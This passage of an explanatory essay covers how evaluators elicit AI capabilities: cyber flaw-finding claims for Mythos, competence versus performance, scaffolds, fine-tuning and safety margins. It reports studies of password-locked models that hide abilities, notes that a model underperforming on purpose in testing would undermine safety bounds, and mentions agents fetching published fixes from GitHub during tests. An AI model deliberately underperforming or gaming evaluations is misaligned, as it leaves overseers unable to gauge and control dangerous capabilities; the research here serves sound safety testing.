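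A follow-up made the first result much less impressive. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave six models the FreeBSD code from before and after its developers fixed the flaw, three times each. All six reported the flaw in the faulty version every time. Only one consistently recognized that the repaired version was safe, and three reported a flaw in it every time. A model that always answers "flawed" would pass the original test. If one piece of code in a thousand had a flaw, that model would also raise 999 false alarms for each real flaw it found.

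Critics also objected that the small models had too much help. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* says that AISLE told them where to look and hinted at what was wrong. Fort had acknowledged that the experiment didn't cover searching a whole program. Replying to the LessWrong version of the critical essay, Fort called the small-model tests toy experiments and said that AISLE's full system should be judged by its real discoveries. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. These discoveries are better evidence than the small-model tests that other models can find flaws Mythos missed, but they don't show what either search cost.

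The most skeptical verdict came from Stenberg (2026), the founder and lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *curl up 2026 summary* and an earlier post describe a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that weren't security flaws, nearly all of them real. Other AI tools had already led to 200–300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools.

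That comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage, as Stenberg partly recognizes, because earlier tools had the first chance to find curl's easy bugs. A heavily checked program resembles a nearly saturated test, on which even a much better model can gain only a little. But curl still had flaws to find. By late May, its team had confirmed a record twelve for the next release, amid many reports from researchers who were mostly using AI. At least some of those flaws were presumably in the code when Mythos scanned it. Mythos had found one of the twelve in a single scan, and many people using a variety of tools had found the rest.

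Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was mainly better at judging which ones were serious and at avoiding false alarms. Those improvements could matter a good deal because people have to check every report. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw and at least make the program crash. Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5, 80%.

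## What it means to have a capability that does not show

Evaluators sometimes say that a model had an ability all along and that earlier tests missed it. Park and colleagues had good evidence for this claim about their image networks, which could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts could get them to. If the claim is right, a sudden rise in the score comes from a change in the testing, and the capability arrived earlier, perhaps gradually. But almost any system will succeed with enough help, so the claim holds only if the help revealed an ability the model already had rather than supplying it.

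### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language, their competence, from what they do with it, their performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar but make these mistakes because their memory and attention are limited. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

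Lacking an ability and being unable to show it can lead to the same failure on a test, so psychologists change the test to tell them apart. Babies drop toys, but they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They may understand that objects need support but have trouble controlling their hands. A changed test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who still never learned its grammar.

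*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair test conditions, which avoids the awkwardness of talking about what a neural network "knows". Test results may not reflect competence, as when a student passes only by cheating or a competent student fails because of anxiety. The paper describes three things that can hide a model's competence. The test may demand an additional skill, such as counting letters in a puzzle about analogies. It may allow too little computation, like asking a person to do a sum without pen and paper. Or another process inside the network may interfere, as memorized answers did in Nanda's network.

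To the objection that a competence so easily disrupted is merely fragile, Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can separate the working mechanism from whatever interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues did this for one small network, but researchers usually can't do it for a large commercial model. Without that evidence, they may call conditions "fair" only because the model succeeded under them.

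### What "trying" means for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the view, which they think most researchers in the field hold, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software, because they count only the trained network as the model.

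On this view, a coincidence can count as a capability. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

They call this "trying", without implying that the model wants anything. Their test is whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is trying to add should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces "+". The model told to output 57 fails the first part of the test, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model can also try and fail, for example if its sums are always one too low.

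An evaluator counts successes only among the requests the model attempts. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and succeeds on nine of the other ten. Its raw score is 9%, but its success rate on attempted requests is 90%. That rate is uncertain because ten attempts are few and the refused requests may have been harder.

A model's tendencies can lower its score in ways other than refusal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that prefers red and has to choose the pot with more money. Offered $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, it may choose the red pot even if it can compare the sums. Greater capability should never make success less likely, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak for a task. Measuring capabilities and tendencies together predicted models' results better than measuring either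 alone.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a difficult case for their account, in which further training works so well that no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. One repair is to require that the model could readily do something that would lead to the result. The two-part test is also limited because it can't distinguish real understanding from an imitation that gives the same outputs in every condition, and because almost any change to the input is relevant for some tasks, such as translation.

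Harding and Sharadin's definition is also easy to satisfy, because it requires success only under "some set of conditions". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead requires good average performance across a range of prompts. A model that succeeds with only one prompt in fifty could have the capability by the first definition and lack it by the second. The first is more useful to someone worried about a determined attacker, and the second to someone choosing a model for ordinary users. The two definitions could give quite different dates for when the same capability arrived.

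### Four kinds of help

A model given the answer key to an exam can score 100%. If you then change the questions but leave the old key in place, a model that was only copying will keep giving the old answers. Its original score showed only that it could copy. Much the same is true of a model that has memorized a published test. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset of causes and effects.

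Harding and Sharadin's definition is harder to apply to a model that uses a calculator. A model that passes its arithmetic to a calculator changes its answer when the numbers change and keeps it when only the wording does, so it counts as trying. They treat surrounding software as part of the conditions, so their definition, read literally, credits the model with being able to multiply twenty-digit numbers. They suggest treating especially complex scaffolding as part of a new model, but a calculator is simple. Their account explains what an attempt is better than it explains how to divide the credit for a success between the model and its tools.

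Comparing a model's results with and without a calculator can help show which part of a task the calculator did. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures success on a task under three conditions: the model does the necessary earlier steps itself, receives correct versions of them, or receives false ones. Suppose a model solves 30% of word problems alone and 90% when a calculator gives it the results of the sums. The model can evidently work out which sums to do, and the calculator revealed that ability as well as supplying the arithmetic. If the model also accepts absurd results from a broken calculator, it probably has little sense of how large the answer should be.

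Training a model on a thousand more examples changes the network, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model. But if the extra training takes very little computing power compared with the original training, they accept its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. This inference can fail, because a model might learn a newly invented code from a thousand examples even though it can't have known the code before. Success after so little training shows that the original model was close to having the ability, which may be all a safety tester needs to know.

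Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any answer by luck, but nobody would say it can do everything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds, one near zero for tasks effectively impossible for a model and a higher one for tasks it solves reliably. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts may fall between them. If the answer is 50 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the random program would succeed about once in 10²³⁵ attempts, so the model clearly has something the random program lacks. If each token is right independently, the model needs only a 76% chance per token to succeed once in a million attempts.

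With a program that recognizes correct answers, three million attempts would very probably be enough to complete the task. At a cent per attempt, that could cost $30,000.

A definition that requires reliable success can also create a jump. If the success rate starts at one in a million and doubles every month, it passes 50% after about 19 months. A tester who requires 50% will say the capability arrived then, and one who requires 10% will say it arrived about two months earlier, even though the success rate doubled in those months just as it did in every other month.

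### Telling the two apart

An obvious check is to measure how much information about the answers the help contains. A key to 100 four-option questions holds 200 bits, or two per question. Choosing the best of 1,000 general prompts adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the model were only guessing, it would score about 25% with a typical prompt and about 40% with the luckiest of the thousand. A score of 80% would therefore have to come mostly from the model, provided that nobody put answers into the prompts. This check can detect an answer key, but it would miss a short program for multiplication, which contains no list of answers and can still answer endless questions.

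Testing on new tasks has the same weakness, because a calculator also works on new sums. Failure on new tasks can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool.

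A better check is to give the same help to a weaker model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang used similar logic in 2019 for probes. These are small classifiers trained to read information, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. A probe might learn the task by itself and reveal nothing about the network, so Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on control tasks with randomly assigned labels. A probe that did about as well on those as on the real task was probably just memorizing.

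For help given to a model *m* and a weaker model *w*, the comparison is

$$D = (S_m^{\text{aided}} - S_m) - (S_w^{\text{aided}} - S_w)$$

where *S* is the score. If a calculator raises both models from 10% to 95% on sums, *D* is zero, and the calculator probably supplied the arithmetic. If a thousand examples raise a trained model from 10% to 80% and an untrained one from 0% to 5%, *D* is 65 points, and most of the gain depended on something the trained model already had. Park's interventions pass a test of this kind, since they failed on earlier copies of the same networks.

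The comparison isn't decisive either. A weak model may gain nothing from a calculator because it can't operate one, in which case a large *D* reflects skill with tools rather than arithmetic. Differences in training can also distort the comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers used more knowledge of the test tasks in training. They find that this practice, which isn't cheating, also distorts claims about emergent abilities. Giving every model the same training on the task before the test can reduce this problem.

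Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes weakening the help in steps. If performance declines gently, the help was supporting a real ability. If performance collapses, the help was standing in for a missing one. Reynolds illustrates this with invented figures for two systems that retrieve facts:

| System | Full help | Weakened help | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks facts up in a database | 80% | 70% | 65% |
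| Relies on facts held in its current text | 80% | 45% | 20% |

Reynolds suggests that when help only supports a real ability, weakening it should lower the score by less than 20 points at each step, and treats a loss of more than 30 points at the first step as a sign that the ability is missing. Whether a model meets these cut-offs depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose that weakening the help lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99% to 95% and then to 90%. With exact matching on ten-token answers, the score falls from 90% to 60% to 35%. The first loss is slightly over 30 points before rounding, so a small decline in per-token accuracy would count as a sign of a missing ability. People with real ability also need some kinds of help. A skilled mathematician, for example, may be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper.

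| Help | Contains the answers | Works on new tasks | Helps a weaker model as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calculator, for sums | No | Yes | Yes, if it can operate one |
| A thousand training examples | Not if the test is separate | Has to be tested | Usually not |
| A million attempts and a checker | Only in the checker | Where a checker exists | Usually not |

The last column seems the most informative because only it groups the calculator with the answer key. But one kind of help can do both jobs, as the calculator does on word problems, so it's often better to judge the parts of the task separately than to look for one verdict.

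### How test formats hide ability in small models

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that have nothing to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two formats for each of four abilities:

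| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability in the passage |
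| Recognizing a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

Scores were generally lower in the more demanding format, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This link was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers, though the gaps in the Pythia family stayed fairly flat on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, on number patterns and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in training when tested in the less demanding format.

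Guessing may explain part of the gap in the first two rows. A model that is only guessing will sometimes rank the right answer first in a short list, but will almost never write it on its own. The other two rows avoid this problem. Word prediction gives the stronger evidence of the two, because the grammar result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046) and two families did little better than guessing when asked directly.

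The size of a gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. For three of the four abilities, Hu and Frank used log odds, which give more weight to differences near 100% than percentage points do.

A demanding test format can make steady growth in an ability look sudden. Suppose a test requires the ability and two other skills, such as interpreting the question and following the answer format. As models grow, their chance of succeeding at each rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A test of the ability alone would show this steady rise. If the three are independent, scores on the test that requires all of them would rise from 0.8% to 6%, 22%, 51% and 100%. Hu and Frank also link demanding formats to emergent abilities, although they didn't retest any of the well-known jumps.

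Small models do sometimes lack the ability. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports research in which some small models couldn't reliably learn rare tasks even after extremely long training. The cause of a failure can also be unclear in larger models. GPT-3.5 gets worse at a memory test when it has to compare each item with the one three places back instead of two. An earlier study attributed this to limited working memory, but Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that the model may have misunderstood the task.

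A test poorly suited to a system can also hide a jump. In an experiment Firestone describes, people recognized objects from small patches of photographs almost perfectly, but their accuracy plunged once the patches shrank below a critical size. Image networks declined gradually on the same patches, which the researchers had chosen by testing people. The contrast seemed to show a deep difference between people and machines, but when another group chose patches by testing the networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

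### From a score to a capability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Harding and Sharadin list several signs of this: the tasks look relevant, other tests of the same ability give similar results, and tests of different abilities are sufficiently distinct. The tasks should also resemble those the model will be given in use. BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using crude rules such as looking for shared words. Its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

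Even accurate data is evidence of a capability only if someone has established how the two are related. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the example of California's reports of disengagements from autonomous driving during tests on public roads. Even if every company counts these events correctly, a company that tests on easier routes may report fewer, so a low count doesn't by itself show that a car is safer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failed question as an observation and not a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer. It defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks.

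To show that a capability jumped, a test has to measure the same thing before and after the jump. Small models may fail a written arithmetic test because they can't follow the instructions, and large ones because the sums are hard. Low scores then mostly measure instruction following and high scores mostly measure arithmetic, so a steep rise between them could come from an improvement in either. If scores also rise sharply at the same model size in a less demanding format, the arithmetic probably improved suddenly. If they rise only in the demanding format, the larger model may just be better at showing what smaller ones could already do.

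When different test formats give different results, researchers can look inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf think this could, in principle, show whether a model lacks a working mechanism or has one that something else suppresses. They also warn that a pattern researchers find inside a network may contribute little to the network's behavior. The evidence is stronger when changing the pattern changes the output.

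## How evaluators draw out capabilities

An evaluator who suspects that a model can do more than it shows can try, roughly from the weakest method to the strongest, better prompts, worked examples, tools and scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. An ability can seem to arrive a year earlier under one method than under another.

### What each method changes and costs

A better prompt changes only the text the model receives, for example by making the instructions clearer or asking for reasoning before the answer. It takes little effort to write, but a model that reasons at length uses more compute. Worked examples also go into the prompt, and the model processes them again with every question.

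Tools and scaffolds change the software around the model, and building them takes skilled labor. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study. The cost of repeated attempts rises in proportion to their number, and a person or program must pick out the right answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, changes the network itself. It requires good examples or a way to score answers, plus access to the model's parameters or to a training service.

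Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such methods on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a method raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and that a model would need training compute *C*′ to reach the higher score without the method. Then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tests was therefore more than 20.

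| Method | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Worked examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
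| 100 attempts and a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from others' published results, so each is rough. The figures also describe the models available at the time. Developers now build instruction training and step-by-step reasoning into most models, so an evaluator can't get the same gain by adding them again.

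A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can be converted into time ahead of the trend. If developers use four times as much training compute each year and nothing else improves, a CEG of 5 is worth about 14 months and a CEG of 20 about 26 months. But this lead applies only to the test used to measure the gain. A calculator helps with sums but not with translation, while more training compute usually helps with both. The gain can also depend on the size of the model. Step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, so adding it steepens the graph of score against model size.

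### A protocol for elicitation

Evaluators often choose prompts and scaffolds by trial and error, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist meant to fix this. Under the checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot study and keep test data out of the data they use for tuning. They also look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful methods, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI admits that some of this is craft, and treats that part of the checklist as evolving norms.

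More detailed guidance appeared in July 2026 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Drawing on AISI's protocol, it recommends dividing a test into three separate sets of tasks:

| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
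| Exploratory | 2–5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the model's output |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Choosing prompts, settings and other methods |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The reported score, after tuning ends |

The prompt that scores highest on the tuning tasks probably did so partly by chance, as with picking the best of several models. That luck won't carry over to new tasks, so the evaluation set gives a fairer score. But this final score is based on few tasks. If 25 of a test's 100 tasks are left for the evaluation set, a score of 50% has a standard error of ten percentage points.

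The network advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

An evaluator normally can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding models' abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

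The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistakes in faulty programs, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. One solution could hardly have taught a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole program.

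Fine-tuning on one type of problem usually unlocked other types as well, even when each had its own password. It worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on a weaker model's solutions surpassed that model but often stayed well below their own hidden ability, however many solutions they trained on. This is worrying for anyone testing a model that is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it. The locked models also had trouble explaining mistakes even when trained on good examples, probably because they couldn't imitate the examples closely.

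Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain mistakes, but did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward at first. One version of the method generated 640 solutions in each round. If a model solves one problem in a thousand, just over half of such rounds will contain no correct solution.

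*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, which disrupts a network's internal representations. An ordinary password lock only trains the network to give worse answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, but activation steering, which alters a network's internal states while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

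A password lock may be easier to undo than a natural obstacle, because it can work like a simple switch, while a natural obstacle may depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also just trained the good answers into most of the models, which may have made those answers easier to recover. In a smaller experiment, networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that acquired it afterwards. The experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they can't show how much a new tool might add.

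### How much scaffolds matter now

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In ReAct, the model thinks, acts and looks at the result in a single loop. The planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan and then starts afresh to carry it out. Each of five models attempted 139 questions three times with each scaffold, with its reasoning mode off.

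On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study, but it excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds organize the work. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with one and 75% with the other on the harder questions. Some of that difference may be luck, since there were only 86 harder questions.

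METR had found much less difference in February 2026, when it compared its own scaffolds with commercial coding agents. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. Neither pair showed a statistically significant difference in time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%.

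The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to separate the effect of the scaffold from luck. On 45 hard software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. A gap of several points between two scaffolds, each run once on a few dozen tasks, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

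Exceptions included a scaffold called OpenCode, which scored eight or nine points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not, which probably explains the Qwen result.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly attributes 32% of the variance in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and only 0.3% to the scaffold. But the scaffold sometimes greatly affected token use. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. Under a tight token budget, such differences in token use would lead to differences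 in score.

Scaffolds matter more when a model can hold little text in memory. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) tested two versions of a scaffold on a model limited to about 20,000 tokens at a time. The first kept the whole record of the work, while the second shortened old tool results and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. The model completed 43 of 169 software tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

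Mature scaffolds therefore seem to differ little on ordinary software repair, and large effects tend to appear when one scaffold removes a specific obstacle, such as the lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. A large jump in score after a change of scaffold is a reason to check whether something had been blocking the model.

### Whether stronger models depend on scaffolds less

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with the more elaborate OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, where models fix reported software bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little, the middle ones more and the strongest hardly at all.

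Two tests with more open-ended tasks showed the opposite pattern. In one, ProgramBench, a model has to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better with the elaborate scaffold. Hu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixing bugs is a fairly fixed routine that companies may also have trained their models to follow, whereas extra tools can help more on a large project.

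Starace found both patterns within GAIA. These are the gaps between each Anthropic model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out the faulty attempts:

| Model, weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

A possible explanation is that a scaffold helps only with tasks a model can complete with it but not without it. As models improve, a fixed test eventually has fewer of these tasks, so the models depend less on the scaffold. Harder tests may still have as many as ever. This wouldn't explain every result, however. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, reports that the same scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

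The same component can help in one setting and hurt in another. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues added parts to the minimal scaffold one at a time, specialized helper agents raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on ProgramBench by 5.9 points. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered the score by 4.9 points, apparently because it removed details that were still needed. In Lewis's experiment, however, shortening old results contributed to the improvement because the full record would not fit.

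### How fine-tuning moves a jump

Fine-tuning can change the size of model at which an ability seems to emerge. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied saved copies of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four tests on which weak models did no better than guessing and stronger ones improved. They described each score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

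$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

*L* is the model's loss on its original training text, which falls as models get stronger. *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how fast the score rises once the loss drops below the threshold *E*. Fine-tuning on the task raised *E*, so weaker models could already score better than guessing. Fine-tuning on more examples raised *E* further, though the curve still had a bend.

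Suppose a model needs a certain amount of training compute to pass a test when prompted, but only a quarter as much after fine-tuning. If companies quadruple training compute each year, an evaluator who fine-tunes will find the ability a year earlier than one who only prompts. An evaluator who switches from prompting to fine-tuning during that year will record a sudden jump, even though the models improved at their usual pace.

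Snell and colleagues used this shift to make forecasts. They measured how *E* depended on the number of examples, *D*, and fitted the curve

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they accurately predicted where the ability would appear without fine-tuning on all four tests. On two of them they could do so from models trained with about a quarter of the compute the ability required, but on the other two they needed roughly half. This is a short warning, perhaps less than the gap between two generations of models.

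It is unclear why the shift happens. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up a change that further ordinary training would have produced later.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and safety margins

A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, provided that the successes are genuine. If a model completes 40% of a set of tasks with the best method an evaluator has tried, it can complete about that many, and someone else may find a method that lets it complete more. In Liu and Han's early runs, some models had access to the web, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs because copying a repair doesn't show that a model could have written it.

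Safety decisions usually require an upper bound, since a developer wants to know that nobody will get a model to do something dangerous. Let *S*(*e*) be the model's true success rate with method *e*, *T* the methods the evaluator tried and *U* the methods that users might try. The developer then needs to show that

$$\max_{e \in U} S(e) \le \max_{e \in T} S(e) + \delta$$

where *δ* is a safety margin. The score alone can't establish this. The evaluators must be about as skilled and well equipped as the most capable likely attacker, including in how many tokens they can afford. The test tasks must be no harder than the dangerous ones. Methods must not improve by more than the margin before the next test, which is harder to ensure if the developer has published the model's parameters and anyone can train it further. A model that underperformed on purpose during testing would also undermine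 the bound.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protections start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. If a score of 60% would be dangerous and later methods might add 20 points, protections should start at 40%. The size of the buffer is difficult to choose. Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's score by 3 points on GAIA's easier questions and 28 on the harder ones, so a buffer that is large enough for one test may be far too small for another.

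Developers have begun to accept duties of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

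According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. The methods must also match what likely attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompts and extra computing power while the model runs. The institute's November 2025 review of company practice mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and results from five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

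The state of the art changes, so a test that meets this standard one year may not meet it the next. Thorough elicitation is also expensive for outside evaluators with small budgets, and the international network's guidance leaves open whether a cheaper version would count as good practice.

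## Whether a jump seen only with added tools is real

A new model may do hardly better than an old one in a minimal setup and far better once both have a scaffold. Someone who doubts that AI has jumped in such a case could argue as follows:

1. A capability belongs to the model, not to the software around it.
2. On its own, the new model shows no jump.
3. Therefore the jump belongs to the tools, and AI capability has not jumped.

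*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives some support for premise 1. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the full public set. The results were extremely uneven. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that such scores partly measure how much human intelligence went into the scaffold, and kept specially built scaffolds off its official leaderboard.

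But a technique that starts as an added tool can later become part of the model. According to the same paper, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later developed its own version and built it into a model, o1. Under Premise 1, the gain from much the same idea would be credited to tools in 2022 and to the model in 2024.

Models can also write their own tools. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, play five games through it and rewrite it twice. Across 27 such series, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. The gains on those five games overstated the improvement on unseen ones. Still, if a new model can write a good scaffold and an old one can't, the resulting jump seems at least partly due to the model.

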